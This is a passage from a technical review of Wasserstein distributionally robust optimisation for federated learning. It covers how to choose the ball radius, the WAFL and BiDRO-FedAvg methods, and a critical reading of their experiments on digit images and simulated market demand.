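Blanchet and colleagues make the idea of a smaller ball precise in robust Wasserstein profile inference. They look for the smallest ball that, with a chosen confidence 1 − α, contains at least one distribution, not necessarily P, for which the truly best parameters would be optimal. When the task is to estimate a mean, for instance, shifting every record by the error of the sample mean is enough, so the required radius equals the size of that error. For a fixed number of features, the radius falls as n^(−1/2).

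For linear regression with fixed labels, the recipe assumes independent records, a linear true relationship and noise that is independent of the features. To set the radius, a practitioner estimates the covariance of the features, simulates normal vectors with that covariance and takes a high percentile of their lengths. The radius is this percentile times a constant, divided by √n. The recipe does not require the variance of the noise, which is convenient because estimating it usually means fitting a model first.

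They also give a formula for problems with very many features. It applies when the adversary's cost depends on the largest change in any one feature, the noise is normal and every feature has a mean square of 1:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi}{\pi-2}\cdot\frac{\Phi^{-1}\!\big(1-\alpha/(2d)\big)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ⁻¹ gives percentiles of the standard normal distribution. With 300 features and α = 0.05, the radius is 0.55 for 350 records and 0.10 for 10,000. Going from 10 features to 300 raises the radius by only about a third, whereas under the coverage rule the exponent would change from 1/10 to 1/300. The formula seems more cautious than necessary, because the general recipe takes the square root of a bound on the squared distance, which would make the leading factor √(π/(π − 2)) ≈ 1.66 instead of 2.75.

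This method's guarantee is weaker than a certificate for the trained model. As n grows, the worst-case risk at the robust solution stays within C/√n of the lowest achievable risk with probability at least 1 − 2α, but C depends on that lowest risk and on the variance of the loss, which are both unknown. The radius has no fixed upper limit, but it has to keep shrinking as n^(−1/2), or the worst-case risk may not stay that close. In simulations, the lowest achievable error was 100, and the worst-case risk exceeded it in 96% to 98% of runs, slightly more than the target of 95%. With 300 features and 350 records, however, the trained model's average test error was 123, so a worst-case risk above 100 could still be below the model's error.

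Blanchet and colleagues also compared the radius from their formula with one chosen by cross-validation. Cross-validation had a lower test error with 350 records (117 against 123) but a higher one with 10,000 (113 against 106). The 10,000-record result is odd, because ordinary least squares had an error of 108 on the same problem, and cross-validation could have come close to that by choosing a penalty near zero. The grid of candidate values may have been poor. On the diabetes data, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.57 for cross-validation and 0.60 for the formula. The formula's clearest advantage is that it requires only one training run, which would save a lot of communication in federated learning.

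Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, objects that a result for infinitely many records is of limited use when robustness matters most for small samples. Gao's own theorem applies at finite n and for p between 1 and 2. It sets the radius at order n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms, and shows that with high probability every candidate model satisfies

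$$\text{true risk} \;\le\; \text{worst-case risk} + \epsilon_n$$

where the leftover ε_n is of order 1/n, again ignoring logarithms. This bound does apply to the trained model, because it holds for all candidates simultaneously.

The proof compares the sampling error in the loss with how strongly the loss varies as the data move. If a model's loss varies little, its sampling error is small and the adversary can raise the loss only a little, so the same radius can work for both flat and steep losses. Gao makes this comparison using transportation-information inequalities, which place conditions on the true distribution that a practitioner cannot verify from a sample. At p = 2, the link between the radius and a gradient penalty also requires the gradient of the loss to change smoothly, which excludes standard ReLU networks because they have kinks. Gao gives explicit constants and finds that,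 in several applications, they depend only mildly on the number of features. Because of ε_n, however, the worst-case risk alone is not quite a certificate.

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves that, with high probability, the worst-case risk is itself an upper bound on the true risk, with no leftover term. The result holds for general classes of models, avoids the curse of dimensionality, and extends to regularised versions of the robust problem.

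Le and Malick also prove exact guarantees, and criticise much of the earlier work for relying on approximations, special cases or assumptions that are hard to check. Their result allows arbitrary transport costs and covers deep networks with nonsmooth activations, so it is closer to the models federated learning usually trains. It also covers robust problems with entropic regularisation, which smooths the adversary's choice. The guarantee is useful only up to the critical radius from the regression example.

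Above this limit, the certificate remains valid but becomes uninformative. A larger ball contains every distribution in a smaller one, so the worst-case risk cannot fall as ρ grows, and a certificate that is valid at one radius is valid at every larger one. In the ten-feature example, suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1. Moving the first feature of every record to 1 shifts the records by about 0.5 on average, so at any radius above roughly 0.5 the certificate shows only that the loss is at most 1.

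### Dependent records and shifts that do not shrink

The portfolio experiment supports the faster rate. The best-performing radii fell roughly as n^(−1/2), whereas the coverage rule for ten assets would have reduced them by only 37% between 30 and 3,000 records. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude that the coverage rate is too pessimistic in practice. They also suggest that n^(−1/2) is close to the best possible rate for a certificate, because even with only one portfolio to evaluate, the error of its sample average falls at that rate by the central limit theorem.

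Their investor's records were independent and came from an unchanging distribution, but federated data often meet neither condition. Successive readings from one phone tend to be similar. If each reading appeared ten times, n would be ten times too large, and a radius based on n^(−1/2) would be about 3.2 times too small. A coverage radius with d = 10 would be only about 1.3 times too small. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average distance to Markov chains and some other dependent sequences, but leave the corresponding probability bounds for later work.

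The rate also affects how much clients gain from pooling. Suppose 1,000 clients with the same distribution hold 1,000 records each. At a rate of n^(−1/10), a ball around one client's records needs only twice the radius of a ball around the pooled data. At n^(−1/2), it needs about 32 times the radius. (A method with a separate ball for each client must also make all the guarantees hold together.)

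Any radius that falls to zero has a more basic problem if the data change after training. Suppose every record in the ten-feature example later moves by 0.2 in the direction that most increases the model's loss. To certify all weighted sums, the radius must cover both the shift and the sampling error, so it must be about 0.24 with 1,000 records and 0.204 with 100,000. The formula for sampling error alone gives 0.039 and 0.0039. Collecting more data under that formula therefore reduces the protection against the shift. Cross-validation has the same weakness when the validation records come from the same source as the training records, because they don't reflect the shift.

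If the ball contains P, adding s to the radius covers a later shift of known size s, by the triangle inequality. This argument fails for the smaller radii, because P may lie far outside the ball. Adding s still works for weighted sums of features, but a general loss needs a separate proof. The analysis by Blanchet and colleagues and Gao's bound address only the distribution that produced the records, whereas Azizian and colleagues state that their guarantees can also cover distribution shifts at test time.

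In other theorems, the radius stays fixed as n grows. Gao cites examples by Lee and Raginsky, Sinha and colleagues, and Najafi and colleagues, which address distribution shift or adversarial attacks rather than sampling error.

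## WAFL: one ball around the pooled data

When the radius has to cover later shifts as well as sampling error, a formula based on the number of records can't set it, so someone has to tune it. WAFL (Wasserstein distributionally robust federated learning), introduced by Nguyen and colleagues in 2022, is an early method of this kind. It places a single Wasserstein ball with p = 2 around the pooled records of all clients. In training, the user sets the adversary's penalty γ per unit of squared distance instead of the radius ρ, which then depends on γ, the model and the data.

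*Real-Time Edge Intelligence in the Making* (2020) had already used the penalty in federated meta-learning, where clients jointly train a starting model that each adapts to its own data. WAFL instead trains one model for all clients. Le, Nguyen and colleagues later presented WAFL as a method for mobile devices in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning for Mobile Edge Networks* (2024), and Le included it among four methods for devices with limited resources in *Optimised Resource-Constrained and Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Edge Learning* (2025). Other work has changed the ambiguity set. *FDR-SVM* (2024) and *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning* (2025) give each client its own ball, and *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) adds protection against outliers.

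### From a radius to a penalty

For a given model θ, the adversary looks for the distribution Q with the highest expected loss, subject to an average squared distance of at most ρ². A standard way to handle such a budget is to replace it with a price. Suppose the adversary pays γ per unit of squared distance and receives a fixed allowance of γρ². For any Q in the ball, the allowance covers the cost, so

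$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z',\theta)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(z',\theta)-\gamma\, d(z,z')^2\big] \;\le\; \gamma\rho^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\varphi_\gamma(z,\theta)\big]$$

where π is the cheapest transport plan from the training data P̂ to Q, and

$$\varphi_\gamma(z,\theta) = \sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z',\theta)-\gamma\, d(z,z')^2\big\}$$

is the surrogate loss, the most the adversary can get out of record z after paying for the move. The second inequality holds because no plan can do better than choosing the best destination for every record separately.

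Every γ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Nguyen and colleagues use a theorem by Gao and Kleywegt which shows that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z,\theta)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^2+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\varphi_\gamma(z,\theta)\big]\Big\}$$

This is the dual of the robust problem. Let γ* be the penalty that attains the minimum.

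An exact method would recompute γ* whenever the model changed. WAFL keeps γ fixed, so γρ² is a constant that training can ignore. The training objective is then the average surrogate loss, and each client can compute its own part without knowing anything about the others. If the radius were fixed instead, all clients would share one budget, so how far one client's records could move would depend on how far the others' had moved. WAFL also fixes γ because γ* may be too small for the adversary's problem to be easy to solve.

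### A training round

A round of WAFL differs from a round of FedAvg only in the clients' local steps. At each step, a client draws a small batch of its records and alters each one by gradient ascent on the loss minus γ times the squared distance the record has moved. The client then updates the model using the gradient of the ordinary loss at the altered records.

WAFL requires the same amount of communication as FedAvg but much more computation. Nguyen and colleagues used 40 ascent steps on handwritten digits and 10 on colour photographs, so each model update required roughly 41 and 11 gradient calculations, respectively, instead of one. *Learning Robust to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data* describes a variant that reduces computation by taking a single ascent step, and another that solves the adversary's problem to a chosen accuracy.

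Gradient ascent is reliable when the penalty is large enough. Let H be the loss's smoothness constant, which limits how fast its gradient can change as a record moves. If γ > H, the penalty for moving a record curves upwards faster than the loss can, so the adversary's objective has a single peak and gradient ascent approaches it quickly. (For squared Euclidean distance, γ > H/2 is enough.) Below the threshold there may be several peaks or none, so the ascent can stop at a poor one or keep moving the record farther away.

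A penalty just above H also slows training. The surrogate's smoothness constant includes a term proportional to 1/(γ − H), and the convergence theorem requires smaller model updates as this constant grows.

In practice, nobody knows H for a deep network. It changes with the weights during training, and a ReLU network has no finite H. The condition γ > H is therefore a reason to avoid very small penalties, but it doesn't provide a usable lower limit for γ.

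### Converting a penalty into a radius

The one-variable regression has an exact conversion. Let r = y − θx be the model's error on a record, and suppose the adversary moves x by Δ. It maximises

$$(r-\theta\Delta)^2-\gamma\Delta^2$$

If γ > θ², the best move is Δ = −θr/(γ − θ²). The root-mean-square of these moves is the induced radius, the distance the worst-case distribution actually travels:

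$$\rho_{\text{induced}} = \frac{|\theta|\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)}}{\gamma-\theta^2}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\gamma^* = \theta^2+\frac{|\theta|\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)}}{\rho}$$

At ρ = 0.5, where the best slope is 0.711, γ* is about 1.33. It is about 5.67 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.46 at ρ = 0.8. Training with γ fixed at 1.33 gives the same slope as training with the radius fixed at 0.5.

However, the two methods agree only at the end of training. With γ = 1.33, the induced radius is 0.21 for a model with a slope of 0.3 and 1.53 for one with a slope of 1. At slopes above 1.15, moving a record raises the loss by more than the penalty, however far the record moves, so the surrogate loss is infinite. A fixed penalty therefore also limits the size of the weights.

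With a shared penalty, the radius also differs between clients. Suppose the records so far come from one client, whose noise has a variance of 0.25, and a second client's noise has a variance of 1. At the same slope of 0.711 and the same γ of 1.33, the induced radius is 0.50 for the first client and about 0.90 for the second. The second client would need a penalty of about 1.99 to bring its radius down to 0.50.

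Fixing the radius of the pooled ball wouldn't remove this imbalance, because its dual also has only one γ* for all clients. The adversary uses more of its budget on clients where the model already makes large errors. This allocation is right if any record could shift and only the total damage matters. But WAFL gives a noisy sensor more protection even if its readings are unlikely to drift.

Penalties are also hard to compare between studies. Since γ measures loss per unit of squared distance, it must fall by a factor of 10,000 if a feature changes from metres to centimetres, and it must double if the loss is multiplied by two. The induced radius is easier to interpret and easy to measure, because each client only reports the average squared distance its altered records moved. Nguyen and colleagues measured it on both of their data sets and found that it grew as γ fell.

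### What the generalisation bound guarantees

The main theorem for WAFL concerns excess risk, which is how much worse a model does on a distribution than the best available model for that distribution. With high probability, for every distribution Q within ρ of the clients' true pooled distribution, the trained model's excess risk is at most a sampling term plus any optimisation error plus

$$2L\rho+|\gamma-\gamma^*|\rho^2$$

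where L limits how much the loss can change per unit of distance. The first part allows for the spread of the ball: any two distributions in it are at most 2ρ apart, so a model's expected loss can differ between them by at most 2Lρ. The second part is the cost of training with a convenient penalty instead of γ*.

The theorem requires both γ ≥ L/ρ and γ ≥ H. Since γ* is never above L/ρ, the guarantee covers only penalties at least as large as γ*, which make training no more cautious than the ball requires. For a given γ, the theorem doesn't apply to radii below L/γ, so the error term is at least 2L²/γ. If L were 1, this minimum would be 0.2 for γ = 10 but 4 for γ = 0.5, while guessing uniformly among ten classes has a log loss of only 2.3. More data doesn't reduce this minimum, and raising γ to reduce it also makes WAFL more like FedAvg.

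A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives no reason to expect WAFL to do better than FedAvg under shift. Moving from the pooled distribution to any Q in the ball changes every model's expected loss by at most Lρ, including the loss of the best model for Q. Any model's excess risk can therefore rise by at most 2Lρ, however it was trained. FedAvg's target, the model with the lowest average training loss, has a bound of the same form without the |γ − γ*|ρ² term. The theorem shows that robust training does limited harm, but any evidence that it does better than FedAvg under shift has to come from experiments.

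The bound also doesn't benefit from pooling. Its sampling term is a weighted average of terms that shrink as 1/√n_i, where n_i is the number of records at client i. If 100 clients hold 525 training records each, this average is ten times as large as a term that shrinks as the square root of the total, 1/√52,500. Nguyen and colleagues also derive a radius from the coverage rule. For 784-pixel images with as many effective dimensions as pixels, a hundredfold increase in records would reduce that radius by about 0.6%, so the rule is little help in choosing a radius.

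### Attacks on digits and photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested WAFL on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They divided MNIST among 100 clients, giving each client two of the ten digits, and CIFAR-10 among 20 clients, giving each three of the ten classes. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST and a convolutional neural network on CIFAR-10. Ten clients took part in each of 200 rounds.

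To simulate distribution shift, they altered some clients' test images with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss while keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. On MNIST, ε was 0.3 and the attack took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, ε was 8/255 and the attack took 10 steps of 2/255.

On unaltered images, WAFL matched or slightly beat FedAvg when the penalty γ was between 0.5 and 1 on MNIST and between 10 and 20 on CIFAR-10. With 40% of clients under attack, its advantage was clearer, and smaller penalties helped up to a point. For the remaining experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose γ = 0.5 on MNIST and γ = 10 on CIFAR-10. They calculated that penalties of 0.05 and 0.5 matched the strength of the attack, so the chosen values were 10 and 20 times as large.

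For small movements, the induced radius is roughly inversely proportional to γ. The chosen radii were therefore probably much smaller than the attack, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. (In the regression, raising γ tenfold from 1.33 reduces the induced radius from 0.5 to 0.04.)

One reason for preferring a smaller radius is that 60% of the clients received no attack, so too much caution would have reduced accuracy on most of the data. The unattacked clients also make the pooled shift smaller. If 40% of the records move a distance D and the rest stay put, the p = 2 distance is at most 0.63D, which is too small a reduction to explain a factor of 10 or 20. Another possible reason is that gradient ascent failed at the matched penalties because they were below H, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest can happen when γ is too small. The experiment can't separate excessive caution from failed optimisation.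 The matching also depends on the distance measure, since changing each of 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by 8.4 in Euclidean distance.

The main comparison varied the share of attacked clients from 20% to 80%. Every method lost accuracy as the share rose, and FedAvg lost the most. WAFL had the highest accuracy throughout. With 80% of clients under attack, it correctly classified over 50% of the MNIST images and nearly 45% of the CIFAR-10 images. DRFA and agnostic federated learning, which only reweight clients, did much worse than methods that train on altered images, as expected under this kind of shift.

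Nguyen and colleagues seem to have selected γ on the same test images used for these results. They report the good ranges of γ for the clients' held-out test data, and the appendix describes a split into 75% training and 25% test data with no validation set. The bias is probably small. MNIST has about 17,500 test images under this split, so picking the best of a few penalties on them would inflate the results by well under one percentage point. It matters more that they could see how WAFL performed under the attack before settling on γ. Someone deploying a model usually can't test it on the shift it will meet, so the results show how WAFL can perform with a well-chosen penalty, but not how to choose one.

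### Federated adversarial training

The closest competitors in these experiments were two forms of federated adversarial training, in which clients train on attacked copies of their own records and the server averages their models as usual. FedPGD uses the same multi-step attack as the tests, and FedFGSM uses a one-step version that needs less computation. Both move each record by at most ε.

If both use the same measure of distance, this limit is stricter than a Wasserstein ball of radius ε, which restricts only the average movement. In the regression with a slope of 0.711, an adversary that can move each reading by at most 0.5 raises the average squared error to 0.79 if the errors are normally distributed. The Wasserstein adversary with ρ = 0.5 raises it to 0.87. It moves a reading by 0.26 when the model's error is 0.3 and by 0.87 when the error is 1.

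Whether a per-record limit or an average limit is better depends on the threat. A per-record limit suits an attacker who must keep every altered image looking normal, while an average limit suits changes that affect a few records severely, such as a partly blocked camera. The tests used a per-record attack, which should have favoured FedPGD, so WAFL's lead is somewhat surprising. WAFL's tuned penalty may explain part of the lead.

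Training on attacked records can also make the clients more different from one another. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, bound the difference between one client's gradient and the average gradient. Their bound is proportional to a measure of client heterogeneity that includes how much the attack changes the data, and it grows with ε. An upper bound can't prove that heterogeneity increases, but a similar effect occurs in the regression. With γ = 1.33 and a slope of 0.711, the surrogate loss is 1.62 times the ordinary loss for every client, so the difference in loss between the quiet and the noisy client grows from 0.75 to 1.21.

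Ding and colleagues also bound the finite-sample generalisation gap on attacked records. For one common way of smoothing the adversarial loss, and ignoring constants, their bound after T rounds is

$$\varepsilon\, T\log T + \frac{T\sqrt{\Delta\log T}}{m\, n_{\min}} + \frac{(1+\varepsilon)\,D_{\max}\,T\log T}{m\, n_{\min}}$$

where m is the number of clients, n_min is the smallest client's number of records, Δ is how far the starting model's risk is above the lowest possible risk, and D_max measures heterogeneity. More records reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. The bound therefore favours weaker attacks and fewer rounds, although it can't tell anyone which ε to use, because it ignores the accuracy gained from robustness.

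The first term arises because the maximum of a smooth loss over a limited region may have kinks, and standard proofs of generalisation need smoothness. Ding and colleagues compare three remedies and find that averaging the loss over small random changes to the model's parameters gives the best bound. When clients are very different, they recommend a variant of adversarial training that gives some clients' models more weight when the server averages them. WAFL avoids the kinks by using a surrogate loss that is smooth whenever the ordinary loss is smooth and γ > H. This means it can't use a penalty below H, which rules out the largest radii.

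### Moving the centre of the ball

A shift needs a smaller radius if the ball's centre is closer to the deployment data. WAFL can move the centre by changing the clients' mixture weights λ. If some records Q̂ from the target are available, the natural choice is the λ that minimises the Wasserstein distance from the pooled data to Q̂. Nguyen and colleagues replace this with a simpler problem:

$$\min_\lambda\;\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,W_2^2(\hat P_i,\hat Q)$$

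where P̂_i is client i's data and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The squared distances are fixed numbers, so this is a linear programme, and it has a trivial solution. Any weight on a client other than the nearest one raises the weighted average, so the nearest client gets all the weight unless there is a tie.

Suppose one client's records are all at 0, the other's are all at 1, and the target has 60% of its records at 0 and 40% at 1. Pooling the clients 60:40 reproduces the target exactly. The squared distances from the target to the two clients are 0.4 and 0.6, so the linear programme puts all the weight on the first client and leaves a distance of √0.4 ≈ 0.63. The method always puts all the weight on one source instead of mixing them. A linear programme can also minimise the true distance by solving for the weights and the transport plan together, but this requires comparing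 all clients' records with the target at once.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on three digit datasets: MNIST, the smaller handwritten set USPS, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They trained on two datasets, each held by one client, and tested on the third, the target. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the target.

| Method | MNIST and SVHN → USPS | MNIST and USPS → SVHN | USPS and SVHN → MNIST |
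|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, weighted by records | 59.0 | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| FedAvg, equal weights | 58.7 | 14.9 | 52.1 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 60.1 | 15.0 | 52.4 |
| DRFA | 61.6 | 15.1 | 53.0 |
| WAFL | 65.6 | 16.6 | 58.1 |

WAFL led in every column, by 4.0 and 5.1 points over DRFA when the target was handwritten. On SVHN, no method did much better than the 10% expected from random guessing.

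The weights seem to explain much of this. When the target was MNIST, weighting by records gave SVHN about 90% of the influence, and FedAvg's accuracy was 16.1%. Equal weights raised it to 52.1%. SVHN was the most distant of the three collections, so the linear programme should have given USPS all the weight, continuing the shift away from SVHN. WAFL would then have trained on a single client. A fair test of its robustness would compare it with ordinary training on that same client, but the table doesn't include this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned every method for its best accuracy on the target, which requires labelled target data that a real application may not have.

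When there is no particular target, the aim might be a ball that reaches every client. For this, Nguyen and colleagues propose minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,W_2^2(\hat P_i,Q)$$

over both the weights λ and a central distribution Q. This problem has a trivial solution as well: give one client all the weight and set Q equal to that client's data, and the sum is zero. The accompanying bound on the distance to each client divides by that client's weight, so it is undefined for all the others. Minimising the largest distance to any client would fit the aim better.

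With equal weights held fixed, the best Q is the Wasserstein barycentre, which Lau and Liu propose as the centre of the ball in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022). For one client with all its records at 0 and another with all its records at 1, the barycentre has all its mass at ½, whereas the pooled data have half at 0 and half at 1. A ball around the barycentre needs a radius of 0.5 to reach both clients, compared with 0.71 for a ball around the pooled data. However, a barycentre can consist of records no client would ever produce. No client in this example has a record at ½, and a barycentre of handwritten 3s and 8s could contain shapes that are neither.

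## BiDRO-FedAvg: different penalties for different clients

WAFL charges every client the same penalty, so the clients where the model makes large errors get the most protection, even if their data are plentiful and unlikely to drift. BiDRO-FedAvg, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives each client its own penalty, so a client with 25 records can have a larger ball than a client with 600. It also lets the adversary choose the mixture weights, as agnostic federated learning does. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data*, present a conference version called BiDRO-FL, in which every client takes part in every round. (Both papers write ε for the radius ρ, and ρ for the penalty γ.)

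### A ball for each client, in any mixture

The ambiguity set consists of all distributions of the form

$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i Q_i,\qquad W_p(Q_i,\hat P_i)\le\rho_i$$

where the mixture weights λ are non-negative and sum to 1. FDR-SVM also puts a ball around each client's data but fixes the weights, and *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) likewise gives each client its own radius.

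A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on one client:

$$\sup_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z,\theta)] \;=\; \max_i\;\sup_{W_p(Q_i,\hat P_i)\le\rho_i}\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(z,\theta)]$$

A client's radius therefore affects the model only if that client is the worst one, or tied for worst. In the one-variable regression, the quiet client has a noise variance of 0.25 and the noisy client has a noise variance of 1. If the noisy client has a radius of 0.5, its best slope is 0.423. The quiet client can then have any radius from 0 to 1.42 without changing the trained model, because its worst-case risk stays below the noisy client's. Because noise that no model can remove makes the noisy client the worst one, both clients get the more cautious slope of 0.423, although the quiet client's own best slope at a radius of 0.5 would be 0.711.

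### Two routes to coverage

The certificate is valid if the ambiguity set contains the true deployment distribution. Liu and colleagues assume that this distribution is a mixture of the clients' true distributions in unknown proportions. They give two conditions, either of which is enough to make the certificate valid.

One condition is that every client's ball contains that client's true distribution, since the set then contains every mixture of these distributions. If client i's ball misses its true distribution with probability at most β_i and the clients' samples are independent, the condition holds with probability at least ∏(1 − β_i). With 95% coverage for each client, this lower bound is 74% for six clients and 0.6% for 100. Keeping it at 95% with 100 clients requires 99.95% coverage from each ball, but under the coverage rule with ten features, and again taking c₁ = 1, each radius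 would have to grow by only about 10%.

The other condition is that a single client's ball contains the true distributions of all the clients. Suppose these distributions are at most δ apart. If client i's sample is within ρ_i − δ of its own true distribution, then by the triangle inequality it is within ρ_i of every other client's, and therefore of any mixture of them. Only one client has to meet this condition, so having more clients helps. If each of six clients independently has a 60% chance of meeting it, the probability that at least one does is 99.6%.

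With β̄_i as the bound on client i's probability of failure at the reduced radius ρ_i − δ, the guarantee is the better of the two:

$$\Pr(\text{coverage})\;\ge\;\max\Big\{\prod_{i}(1-\beta_i),\;\;1-\prod_i\bar\beta_i\Big\}$$

The second term is zero unless some client's radius is at least δ, so it is useful when clients are nearly identical and have few records. It becomes zero once the clients have collected enough data for all their radii to shrink below δ.

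### How loose the certificate can be

A valid certificate can still be far above the true risk. Suppose every ball contains its client's true distribution and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Liu and colleagues prove that the certificate then exceeds the true risk by at most

$$L\,(2r+\delta)$$

where r is the largest client radius. The factor of 2 arises because the adversary's distribution and the client's true distribution are each within ρ_i of the sample, possibly on opposite sides of it. The δ is there because the adversary may put its weight on the wrong client, which changes the expected loss by at most Lδ.

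With L = 1, δ = 0.3 and a radius of 0.1 for every client, the slack is at most 0.5. Adding a client with few records and a radius of 0.4 raises this limit to 1.1. Collecting enough data from that client to reduce its radius to 0.1 brings the limit back to 0.5, but even unlimited data from every client would only lower it to 0.3.

The proof contains a sharper bound, with twice the average radius under the adversary's weights in place of 2r. A data-poor client loosens this bound only if the adversary puts weight on it, which is fairly likely because a large radius raises a client's worst-case risk. The contribution of δ also shrinks if the adversary's weights are close to the true ones. For example, it is at most 0.4Lδ if the adversary puts all its weight on a client that supplies 60% of the deployment data. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues recommend collecting more data when the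 radii dominate the bound, and otherwise reducing the differences between clients or narrowing the range of allowed weights.

### Penalties in place of radii

BiDRO-FedAvg penalizes the adversary for moving records, as WAFL does, but its penalty coefficient γ_i depends on the client. It does not enforce the radii in training. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given model, the distribution the adversary chooses for a client is also the worst one in the ball whose radius is that client's induced radius. Any other distribution in the ball has no larger a penalty, so if it had a higher expected loss, the adversary would have chosen it instead.

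With this result, each client can check for coverage after training. It solves the adversary's problem accurately for the final model and measures how far its records moved. If the distance is at least the radius needed for coverage, then with the chosen confidence, the average loss on the altered records is an upper bound on the client's true risk. If the distance is shorter, the client cannot draw this conclusion.

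The equivalence between penalty and radius holds for each client separately, but not for the choice of mixture weights. At a fixed radius, a client's worst-case risk is its average surrogate loss plus γ_iρ_i^p. This last term is a constant in WAFL, but BiDRO-FedAvg omits it when comparing clients, even though it differs between them.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for linear regression with p = 2 when the adversary can move both features and outcomes. Let s be 1 plus the sum of the squared feature weights. If the model's error on a record is e and the penalty γ is greater than s, the adversary moves the record by |e|√s/(γ − s), and the surrogate loss is e²γ/(γ − s). The table uses s = 1.5 and compares two clients with the same mean squared error, 0.0136, but different penalties.

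| Penalty γ | Induced radius | Worst-case risk at that radius | Average surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 0.018 | 0.0191 | 0.0161 |
| 5.6 | 0.035 | 0.0254 | 0.0186 |

With fixed radii, the second client's worst-case risk would be 0.0063 higher than the first's. The surrogate losses differ by only 0.0025, so training gives the client with the larger ball less priority than the original problem requires. Adding γ_iρ_i^p back to each client's reported loss would correct this, but it would require choosing the ρ_i first.

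Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, had already posed nearly the same problem for data held in one place, with a separate p = 1 ball for each group. Their algorithm alters every record by gradient ascent, multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of the group's surrogate loss, and updates the model. Liu and colleagues say this formulation has source-specific radii. The problem as stated does have them, but the algorithm uses one γ for all groups and does not use the groups' radii.

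### Training with some of the clients

The conference algorithm needs a reply from every client after each model update. BiDRO-FedAvg avoids this by adapting DRFA's sampling scheme. The main change is that each sampled client takes its τ local steps on records altered under its own penalty.

The weight update uses surrogate losses, whereas DRFA uses ordinary ones. The server picks q of the m clients with equal probability, requests each one's surrogate loss on a single fresh record, and multiplies these losses by m/q to account for the clients it did not pick. Equal probabilities matter because sampling by weight would never pick a client whose weight had fallen to zero, even if its loss had become high.

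Local steps reduce communication but slow convergence. After T steps, with τ close to T^(1/8), the guaranteed distance from the optimum shrinks as T^(−3/8), compared with T^(−1/2) for BiDRO-FL. Halving that distance takes about six times as many steps, compared with four times as many for BiDRO-FL. The proof for BiDRO-FedAvg requires a convex loss, which excludes most neural networks, and penalties large enough for the adversary to have a single best move. As in WAFL, the penalty requirement limits how much robustness a client can have, however few records it holds.

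### The market-demand simulation

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from six markets, ordered from newly emerging to "volatile late". The model predicts demand from a market's maturity, the price and the amount of advertising, all scaled to between 0 and 1. It is linear, although the true relationship is nonlinear.

The six clients have 600, 150, 100, 75, 50 and 25 training records. In deployment the shares are reversed, so the last client goes from 2.5% of the data to 60%. The features of every client except the first also drift, by up to 0.075 in Euclidean distance. BiDRO-FedAvg used penalties of 9.6, 8.8, 7.2, 6.8, 6.0 and 5.6, in the same order as the clients. Its closest competitor used a penalty of 8 for everyone. (This baseline takes its name, DRO-FL, from a method with an outlier-robust distance, but here it has the same transport cost as BiDRO-FedAvg.)

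The table gives the mean squared error in deployment, averaged over ten repetitions. In the first column of results, all clients took part in each of 6,561 steps. In the second, every method had 2,187 communication rounds.

| Method | All clients, every step | Equal number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.0352 | 0.0321 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 0.0148 | 0.0157 |
| DRFA | 0.0148 | 0.0146 |
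| Common penalty of 8 | 0.0142 | 0.0150 |
| BiDRO-FedAvg | 0.0136 | 0.0133 |

Most of the improvement comes from reweighting the clients. When all clients take part, reweighting lowers the error from 0.0352 to 0.0148, which is 94% of the total reduction. Adding a Wasserstein ball with a common penalty lowers the error by another 0.0006, and replacing the common penalty with a separate one for each client lowers it by a further 0.0006.

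The second column tests the penalties less directly. FedAvg, DRFA and BiDRO-FedAvg sampled four clients per round and took three local steps, while the other two methods used all six clients and took one. BiDRO-FedAvg therefore made three times as many model updates as the common-penalty method.

The results also depend on how far the mixture shifts. When the deployment shares equal the training shares, FedAvg has the lowest error, even though the features still drift. With all clients taking part, BiDRO-FedAvg becomes the best method once the mixture has moved halfway to the reversed shares, when the first and last clients each supply 31% of the data. With equal rounds, the mixture has to move 62.5% of the way. On this evidence, there is little reason to use BiDRO-FedAvg if the client shares are expected to stay roughly as they were in training.

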